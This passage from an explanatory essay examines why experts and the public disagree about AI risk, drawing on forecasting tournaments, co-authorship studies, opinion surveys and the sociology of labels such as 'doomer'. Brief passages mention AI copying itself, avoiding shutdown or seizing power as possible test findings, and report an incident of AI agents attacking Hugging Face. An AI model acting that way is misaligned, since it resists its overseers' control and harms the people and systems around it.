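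Respondents became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages had similar effects. Field takes this as support for the idea that experts hold robust and distinct world views. This support is weak because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Answers varied so much that two groups of 22 would often differ by a third of a point by chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. We also can't learn much about the effect of spending a month with the literature from a passage that takes less than five minutes to read.

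### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more demanding test in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. In an earlier tournament, the institute had found that AI experts thought extinction much more likely than "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) did, and that neither group persuaded the other much. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project is also relevant to the blogger Scott Alexander's later suspicion that many tournament participants had hardly encountered the arguments before.

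*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project with two groups of 11 people. The "concerned" group were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

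Both groups' estimates barely moved. The concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, a narrower definition than in the AI Impacts surveys, which include permanent disempowerment. The sceptics had little to do with even the small fall in the concerned group. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

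This kind of stubbornness also occurs in other fields. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and about 41% said it was complicated.

The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI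 systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

The concerned group and the sceptics were much closer in their estimates over a longer period. Participants estimated the chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being because of AI. The median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, so a good part of the dispute is about speed. Several sceptics also thought a 1% risk was alarmingly high, and one said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy.

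The project's main task was to find "cruxes", questions with answers by about 2030 that would change people's minds. As an illustration of a useful crux, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a worried person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. (These figures have to average out to 25%, or she should already have changed her estimate.)

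One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to only one side. Progress in alignment research mattered to the concerned group, while the sceptics were looking for lethal technologies or AI systems that actually tried to seize power.

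The remaining difference was in their starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden human extinction unlikely, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Both starting points are reasonable, and after eight weeks of discussion the groups still disagreed about which comparison fits AI better.

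This is the strongest evidence that more reading and debate alone would not resolve the disagreement. But the institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how far apart ordinary researchers are or how easily they would change their minds. The forecasts are also from 2023. The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would, and asking the same people again would show whether three years of new evidence has persuaded them.

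### Separate communities

People who study the harms of AI work in at least two research communities. AI safety researchers concentrate on controlling very capable systems, while AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague to build into a system.

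Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the other 9.5% as mixed. They classified researchers by their papers in the same way and linked any two who had written together. Among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers each, 83.1% of the links were within one community.

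The separation is real, since random pairing would put only about half the ties within a community. But the paper overstates it by describing the 83.1% as ties between authors who work *exclusively* on safety or ethics. In fact, 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both communities, either within one paper or across several. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned each of them to one side for the calculation. Every tie across the divide must involve a mixed author, because someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have co-written one with someone who has written only pure ethics papers.

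Safety and ethics researchers are connected largely through a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9% when the team shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of this concentration would therefore exist in the same network without any divide, because some people write with far more colleagues than others do.

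Co-authorship data don't capture what people learn by reading researchers they never write with. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the rest, they classed 72 as coexistence (mentioning both sets of concerns without dealing with the tensions between them), 59 as "critical bridging" and 32 as "radical confrontation".

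The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but its scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on detecting bias in loan decisions has no particular reason to discuss loss of control, yet it would count as disengaged. A more informative result is that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field at all. The scores are also fairly uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model's scores until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

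Confrontation was rare on both sides, although it was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%). Despite their separation, the two fields share many problems, including unreliable benchmarks, opaque models and weak governance. Their work is closest on human values, where safety researchers develop methods for training a model on people's preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on such problems, and on cases where one safeguard undermines another. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.

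The split into separate communities helps explain why some researchers study AI takeover and others study discrimination, but it explains less about why researchers disagree on the *probability* of catastrophe, which neither study measured. Both communities think AI is dangerous enough to spend a career on. Most machine-learning researchers belong to neither community, since the 6,442 relevant papers were 6% of those Roytburg and Miller collected.

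### Interests and distance from the technology

Surveys show only small differences between AI company researchers and academics in how worried they are. We would expect company researchers to be much less worried if their obvious incentive to play down the danger were a major cause of the disagreement. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27), but judging from the averages, there were probably only 14 of them, so the gap could easily be chance. They also disagreed more strongly than academics, and even safety researchers, with the claim that safety work often wastes time.

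The UCL survey has many more industry respondents, and its results are mixed. Researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Almost none of them named the environment as their main worry, compared with 2% of researchers in universities, as one would expect if people avoid thinking about the harm their employer does to others. Yet they were more likely to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and neither worry helps a company sell AI. Similar shares of both groups wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training on people's work (43% in industry and 47% in academia).

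These findings don't rule out bias at the leading companies, whose researchers rarely appear in such surveys. "Industry" also includes engineers whose pay hardly depends on whether the public fears extinction. Safety researchers have interests too, because their grants and jobs depend on people taking the risk seriously. Job titles are a crude measure of these interests. It would be better to follow researchers as they move between universities, companies and safety organisations, and see whether their risk estimates change after the move or were already different before it.

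In his work on nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described how people's certainty about a technology varies with their distance from it. The people who build it are uncertain because they see its faults. Those one step away, such as managers and users who are committed to it, mostly see the finished results and feel more confident. Outsiders who distrust the enterprise are also uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because, on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the people in the middle are at the lowest point.

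O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI fits this pattern and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it, but their paper doesn't report a test of this. They asked respondents how much their jobs involved AI (75% said "mostly" and 20% "somewhat"), but the paper doesn't compare these groups' answers. They didn't measure certainty either. A list of people's worries doesn't show how certain they are, since someone can worry that AI will destroy jobs and be completely sure that it will.

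The evidence from the other studies is inconclusive. Field's safety researchers knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the other respondents and gave some of the most lopsided answers, such as 1.29 on turning AIs off. This fits the trough if they are one step removed from the engineering, but many safety researchers test AI systems for a living and could claim to be closer to the faults than anyone. The superforecasters were further from the technology than either group, so MacKenzie's graph would probably place them among the uncertain outsiders, yet they gave a very confident forecast of about 0.1%.

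MacKenzie's idea of a certainty trough is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it on AI risk. A survey could test it by asking respondents for a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and by recording whether they train advanced models, test them, manage people who do either, or only use the products. If MacKenzie is right, the managers and users should give the narrowest ranges.

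## How do the public's views differ from the experts'?

AI researchers disagree with one another, but as a group they are far more hopeful about AI than the public is. In the best-known comparison, 56% of American AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Experts and the public agree more about what could go wrong. Both worry about false information and biased decisions, and more than half of each group doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly.

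### The American surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups using surveys by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits through random samples of home addresses. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States.

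The Pew Research Center listed people who had published or presented at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included NeurIPS, a conference on fairness and accountability, and trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit. Pew counted people on the list as AI experts if they confirmed that their work or research relates to AI. It emailed 7,933 people, and about 13% took part. Pew weighted the public's answers to match the population but could not weight the experts' answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

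| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over 20 years | 15% | 35% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
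| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The public is less hostile than the 17% figure suggests. Another 33% of adults expected good and bad effects in equal measure, and 16% were unsure, so about half took neither side, compared with 29% of experts.

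Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on some areas of life, but not all. In a Pew Research Center survey, 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy. For elections, the figures were 11% and 9%, and a larger share of experts than of the public expected AI to do harm (61% against 50%).

The answers about jobs are similarly mixed. Experts and the public were equally likely (73%) to expect fewer jobs for cashiers, and nearly equally likely to expect fewer for journalists. Experts were much more pessimistic about truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%), while the public was more pessimistic about teachers. Experts were less pessimistic about jobs overall, possibly because they expect new jobs to replace the lost ones. Of the experts, 19% thought AI would create more jobs on balance, and a third thought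 it would make little difference.

The public was also more likely than experts to think that AI would cause "major harm to humans" (35% against 20%), and 46% of experts thought this unlikely. "Major harm" could mean anything from fatal accidents to extinction, so we can't compare these responses with the extinction estimates from AI Impacts. But the responses do show that the typical American expert is less alarmed than the public about serious harm in general.

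### Similar fears, different hopes

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL took some of their questions from British opinion polls to compare AI researchers with the public. They found that 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. The groups differed even more when asked how AI could improve people's lives. Among the public, 36% did not think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

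However, when researchers and the public chose from a list of possible harms, they had the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

The comparison is inexact. The Office for National Statistics polled the British public in 2023, while the researchers answered in the summer of 2024. Only 11% of the researchers who gave a country worked in the UK, but this probably matters little, because the UCL team found no substantial differences on the major issues between its British respondents and the rest. British opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but only a large shift could explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

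The public and researchers can also appear to disagree only because more of the public answer "don't know". In another British poll, 37% of the public said that AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, compared with 47% of academic researchers and 43% of industry researchers in the UCL survey. But 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of the public and between 45% and 49% of researchers said companies should need explicit permission.

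The 2025 survey by Bao and colleagues also compared AI scientists with the public, using a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues give the results:

| | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
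| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. If "sceptical" means seeing high risks and low benefits, and "positive" means the reverse, then nearly all of the disagreement is about the benefits. On that reading, 62% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public, while 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks.

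Other studies find that experts also see less risk than the public. In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated 15 possible developments from a list of 71, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. On average, the experts saw lower risks and greater benefits. Gruetzemacher et al. asked American voters and AI experts about 18 risks, from misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. The voters rated them as more likely and more serious than the experts did.

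These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys asked different questions. The UCL list shows which harms people pick but not how much they fear them, so two groups can choose the same top three and differ in how worried they are. Brauner and colleagues based their risk results on a question about danger "for you personally", and an AI professor may well feel safer than a translator or a cashier. Pew asked how concerned people were about each harm, and its results suggest that the gap between experts and the public depends on the harm. Experts were as worried as the public about false information and bias, but much less worried about job loss and somewhat less worried about losing human connection (37% against 57%).

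### How the choice of experts changes the gap

The experts surveyed in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) were much less optimistic than those in Pew's surveys. The 2025 survey included 76 "practitioners", meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI and rated their own general and technical knowledge of it at 3 or more out of 5. Of these practitioners, 33% expected AI to have a favourable long-term effect on society and 51% expected an unfavourable one. Among the 212 members of the public, 10% expected a favourable effect and 77% an unfavourable one. The gap in optimism was therefore 23 points, compared with 39 in the Pew surveys.

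Chance can't explain the difference between 33% and Pew's 56%, because the margin of error for 76 people is about 11 points. How Loakman and Lin recruited participants probably explains much of it. They used university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and they encouraged participants to pass the link on. Most respondents were European. Their question also gave the next ten years as an example of the long term, while Pew asked about the next 20.

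Pew's randomly recruited panel is a much better guide to public opinion than Loakman and Lin's internet volunteers, 30% of whom worked in technology, although Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for using a panel. Loakman and Lin's study is useful mainly as a warning that a different group of people who could reasonably be called experts can give very different answers.

Among the experts Pew surveyed, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Since the overall figure was 56%, about three-quarters of the experts who answered must have been men. If half had been women with the same views, the overall figure would have been about 50%. The gap between experts and the public is also much larger among men (63% against 22%) than among women (36% against 12%).

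Where the experts worked made less difference to the main result. The Pew Research Center reports that 63% of experts at private companies and 55% of those at universities expected a positive effect. Surveying only company experts would therefore have widened the gap with the public by seven points, and surveying only academics would have narrowed it by one. In all of these groups, experts were still at least twice as likely as the public to be optimistic.

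The choice of experts also affects which harms rank highest. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts to rate risks within their own expertise and to pick the three areas that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Disinformation, the kind of harm that tops the lists of UCL's researchers and the British public, came third with 22.1%. A writer could cite the UCL survey to show that experts share the public's worries, or this one to show that they worry about larger dangers.

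### Expecting progress and welcoming it

Surveys that cover only whether people are excited or concerned about AI can't show how much progress they expect, because a person who expects AI to improve quickly could feel either way.

Experts generally expect more progress than the public does. Experts in Brauner and colleagues' study rated the 71 developments as more likely, on average, to happen within ten years than the public did. In the Pew surveys, 74% of experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts also had a higher opinion of the AI that already existed in 2024. Pew found that 51% of them said it would drive people around better than human drivers, while 19% of the public agreed.

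The public is more inclined than experts to expect AI to become an independent agent, while experts expect it to become a better tool. In the Pew surveys, 40% of adults thought AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on the German study, describes a similar split. The public thought it relatively likely that people would lose control of AI, which the experts considered highly unlikely. The experts thought it much more probable that AI would improve healthcare and help the environment.

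This fits the division between researchers who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent, but the German survey dates from early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Neither Brauner and colleagues nor Pew asked people when they expected AI to gain particular abilities, so their results are only a rough guide to how fast each group expects AI to progress.

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026, 63% held this view, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it too slow (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, as many researchers preferred a faster pace as a slower one.

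In the same poll, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. The shares in 2024 were 35% and 17%, but that question was about the United States rather than society, so the change may be smaller than it appears.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited. On the same question, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since. No change after 2023 was much larger than the latest poll's margin of error of 1.8 points. But the share predicting fewer jobs has risen from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

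These polls covered only the public, so they don't show whether the gap with experts has changed since 2024. Pew conducted the June poll before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so it doesn't reflect reactions to that incident.

### Why the public is less hopeful

O'Donovan and colleagues cite earlier surveys on nanotechnology and synthetic biology in which the public, as with AI, saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. But according to research that Brauner and colleagues cite, health experts tend to take the dangers of smoking and obesity more seriously than the public does.

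Many scientists assume that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, an assumption social scientists call the deficit model. In Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, says that UCL's researchers make this assumption. About 5% of the researchers named public misunderstanding as their biggest worry about AI.

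Some evidence supports the deficit model. Between a fifth and a quarter of the public told Pew they were unsure how AI would affect elections or personal relationships, and Brauner and colleagues cite a study in which people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. The German public also expressed the same general concern about nearly all the scenarios, while the experts' ratings ranged from very positive to very negative. This might mean experts know enough to tell good uses from bad ones. However, each participant rated 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts and 235 members of the public rated each one. With fewer raters, the experts' averages would vary more by chance alone.

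Other evidence points the opposite way. The same review by Brauner and colleagues cites a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw greater risks, and Field found that researchers who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more worried. In Loakman and Lin's survey, members of the public who worked in technology gave much the same answers as everyone else, but there were only about 64 of them, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

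The effect probably depends on what people learn. Hearing that most experts expect fewer jobs for truck drivers might make someone worry more about jobs, while hearing how hopeful experts are about medicine might make them worry less about AI in general. Communications of the ACM also describes a British survey of 3,513 adults in which 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI might help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. People who don't know about a use of AI can't object to it. Knowledge therefore matters, but the deficit model is wrong to assume that more of it would always reassure people.

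Experts may also be more hopeful because they have seen AI do useful things. A researcher whose coding now takes an hour instead of a day has a reason for optimism that many people lack. In the February 2026 poll by Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults said using chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said it hurt. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so about six in ten users said chatbots helped their productivity.

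Concern has not fallen as more people have used AI, however, which suggests that experiencing these benefits is not enough to reduce it. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026 (though the question changed slightly), while concern stayed at about half. Young adults are especially likely to use AI, yet 48% of those under 30 expect it to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

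This is good evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, but it compares age groups, not individuals. Young people who use chatbots may still be more positive than young people who don't. Young people may also have a particular reason to worry, since they are starting their careers. The Pew Research Center found that in June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. A study that followed the same people before and after they started using AI at work would be more informative than either comparison.

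Experts also have more to gain from AI. Their salaries, grants and reputations often depend on it doing well, and three-quarters of them expect to benefit from it personally. But 55% of academics expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 63% of experts in industry and 17% of the public. If money were the main cause of the gap between experts and the public, academics should be much closer to the public than that. Experts are also pessimistic about AI's effects on elections and news, which self-interest doesn't explain.

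Financial interest seems to matter more when the question is about the companies themselves. McClain and colleagues found that 39% of experts in industry had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of experts in universities and 59% of the public. Bias could explain the gap between the two groups of experts, but industry experts may also know more about their employers' precautions, or people who already trusted these firms may have gone to work for them.

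The public has interests too. The 43% of adults who say AI is more likely to harm them than benefit them may be right, and so may the 76% of experts who expect to benefit. A call-centre worker may lose her job to the same system that makes a machine-learning engineer rich. The two groups could therefore disagree about AI's effect on the country partly because they are thinking of different people's gains and losses.

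Experts and the public may also weigh the same risks and benefits differently. Brauner and colleagues examined how strongly people's ratings of an AI development's risk and benefit predicted whether they thought it good or bad overall. Risk counted half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for experts. The two groups' overall views would therefore still differ somewhat even if they agreed about what AI would do.

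These weights don't show that experts care less about people getting hurt. An expert may discount a risk because she thinks engineers can fix it. The gap between male and female experts is harder to explain by differences in knowledge, since both work in the field, but they may specialise in different parts of it. Some disagreements clearly go beyond technical facts. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly rejected the idea that AI can be creative, and their answers depend at least as much on what they mean by creativity as on what they know about AI.

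## What do insults and claims to status do in the dispute?

People who disagree about AI risk also argue publicly about each other. They call their opponents cultists, deniers or shills, and cite prizes and lists of signatures to show that serious people are on their side. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how debates between AI ethics and AI safety researchers, on social media, at conferences and elsewhere, sometimes end in personal and very public confrontations. Such attacks and credentials can help a listener decide whom to believe, but usually much less than the people using them think.

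### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for efforts to separate real science from what lies outside it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists draw this line when they talk to the public, and what they gain by it. Philosophers had long looked instead for a feature that all sciences share and nothing else has, such as making claims that evidence could refute.

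One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who campaigned for public money and a larger place for science in education. When the Church opposed him, Tyndall described science as useful and based on observation. When his rivals were engineers, who could also claim to be useful, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake. Tyndall chose the description that helped his case, but Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science is both practical and theoretical.

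A dispute in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh is closer to the one about AI. Phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and the city's anatomists wanted to keep them out of science. The anatomists and their allies argued that religious and political ambitions had corrupted the judgement of George Combe, the leading local phrenologist. They also argued that his theory was too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public because experts rejected him. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name a single practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo. He lost the dispute, and Edinburgh University refused him a professorship, but some phrenological ideas later entered mainstream psychology.

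People who dismiss AI takeover make similar complaints. They say the fear is a kind of religion, that nothing could refute it, and that its advocates campaign in newspapers instead of convincing their colleagues. People who fear a takeover can answer, as Combe did, that experts have been wrong before. These arguments don't settle who is right about AI. The anatomists were right about phrenology even though they had jobs and authority to protect.

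According to Gieryn, boundary-work is especially likely when a profession wants to expand into someone else's territory, exclude rivals who claim to belong to it, or avoid blame for how others use its work. All three could happen in AI, even through claims that are correct. A computer scientist who claims that only computer scientists can judge which risks society should accept is expanding into politics. Someone who calls safety research a pseudoscience is excluding a rival. A developer who blames every harm on criminals who misuse his product is avoiding blame, much as a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences attributed leaks of military technology to companies and spies rather than university researchers.

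### Status signalling

Status signalling means saying or doing something partly to show one's own standing or group membership, or to lower someone else's standing. Spence (1973) introduced the economic theory of signalling in *Job Market Signaling*, where he asked how an employer can learn from a diploma what kind of worker an applicant will be.

In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Education of level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with an education level of at least 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 if she studied, so she takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive applicant would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she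 studies. The employer can now identify the more productive applicants by their diplomas, even though studying has made nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from the diploma.

A signal is informative only if it is easier to send for people who have the quality in question. An insult is a poor sign of expertise because anyone can type "doomer" or "shill". It may work better as a sign of loyalty, since it is harder to use for someone who wants to keep friends in the other camp. Spence similarly notes that a characteristic may be a useful signal for some jobs and not for others.

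The public wagers between opposing researchers that *Measuring the Machine* mentions are better evidence of sincerity, because a bet looks cheaper to someone who really expects to win it. (A pessimist could never collect on a bet about extinction, of course, unless the other side paid in advance.)

People can also seek status by talking about morality. *Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) defines grandstanding as a contribution to public moral debate that aims to convince others that the speaker is morally respectable. She may have other aims too, but she must want this enough to be disappointed if nobody thought better of her. Grandstanders may "pile on", repeating what others have said to be seen on the right side, or "ramp up", making ever stronger claims to outdo the previous speaker. They may also discredit a rival by implying that the rival is so much less moral than they are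 that he isn't worth listening to.

The two theories differ on motive. Spence points out that a person who gets an education need not think of herself as signalling, whereas typical grandstanding requires a desire to impress. Researchers who warn about extinction and those who mock the warning may gain different admirers without having spoken for that reason.

### Labels from every camp

Most of the common labels contain a claim as well as an insult.

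| Label | Usual target | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Doomer | People who expect an AI catastrophe or want serious precautions | They are gloomy or extreme |
| Cult | The same people | They believe on faith and defer to leaders |
| Luddite | People who want to slow or restrict AI | They are afraid of technology |
| Denier | People who dismiss the danger | They refuse to accept the evidence |
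| Shill | Sceptics and company staff | They say what suits whoever pays them |
| Reckless | AI companies and their leaders | They see the danger and carry on |

"Luddite" was an early insult in the dispute. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI and singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Musk had helped found OpenAI the month before, so he wasn't afraid of technology in general.

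The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI, argued in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that concern about AI risk had developed into a "cult". He added that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers".

People worried about AI risk also dismiss their opponents. In *Time* magazine in April 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark compared the response to superintelligence with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians and journalists refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. In making this comparison, he took the danger for granted and portrayed sceptics as people in denial. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first.

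Writers who describe the whole dispute also choose loaded names. *AI Risks*, an essay by Schneier and Sanders (2023) that first appeared in the New York Times, sorts the participants into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "warriors", who talk about national security, and "reformers", who focus on present harms such as discrimination. Schneier and Sanders say they agree with the reformers that there is already plenty to worry about, which helps explain why only the reformers got a flattering name.

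### The history of "doomer"

"Doomer" was internet slang for a despondent young person before anyone applied it to AI. It is one of several caricatures whose names resemble "boomer", and "OK boomer" was already a standard way to dismiss older people without answering them. By 2023 the word had reached the mainstream press. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites Matteo Wong's "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" (*The Atlantic*, June 2023) and a November TechCrunch article by Alex Wilhelm whose title includes "doomers" and "decels" (people who want to decelerate AI). Government officials have since used the word too.

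On social media, people often use the word to mock, and they apply it to others more often than to themselves. But some people who work on AI safety in and around Berkeley, California, use it as shorthand for a group of colleagues whose views they take seriously.

Critics of the word "doomer" object that it has no agreed meaning. Some people use it only for those who put p(doom) above 80%, while others include anyone who thinks the danger deserves attention. Critics also worry that the word turns a belief into an identity. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% can lower it to 40% next year if the evidence changes, but someone known as a doomer would have to leave a group, and perhaps lose friends, to do the same. These critics would rather describe the belief directly, as in "people who think extinction more likely than not". They consider the extra words an advantage because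 the longer description makes it slightly harder to talk about people instead of arguments.

Defenders of the word reply that no accurate short name exists. "AI safety" now covers work on ordinary faults in today's products, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, has stopped using it for that reason. His substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", never caught on outside a small circle. "AI pessimist" would also describe the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who are equally scathing about the AI industry and predictions of extinction. The defenders add that people who spend large sums on political campaigns can't expect everyone else to do without a name for them.

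That reply is fair when the word names a political movement, since movements need names and often get them from their opponents. It is a weak reason to use the word for a *belief*, because "thinks extinction likely" is short enough to use instead.

The word "doomer" also combines an estimate of the risk with a policy, usually slowing or stopping AI development. The two often don't match, which makes it unclear who counts as a doomer. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% may still want faster progress, while someone who puts it at 1% may want to stop, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

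"Doomer" can refer both to the belief that AI is dangerous and to support for slowing it down, so an objection to one can pass for an objection to the other. An economist who shows that no government could enforce a pause has given a good reason not to attempt one, but no reason to think AI is safe. Evidence that extinction is very unlikely would not settle whether AI development should slow down to protect jobs. "Decel" is as insulting as "doomer", but it refers only to the policy.

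### TESCREAL and its targets

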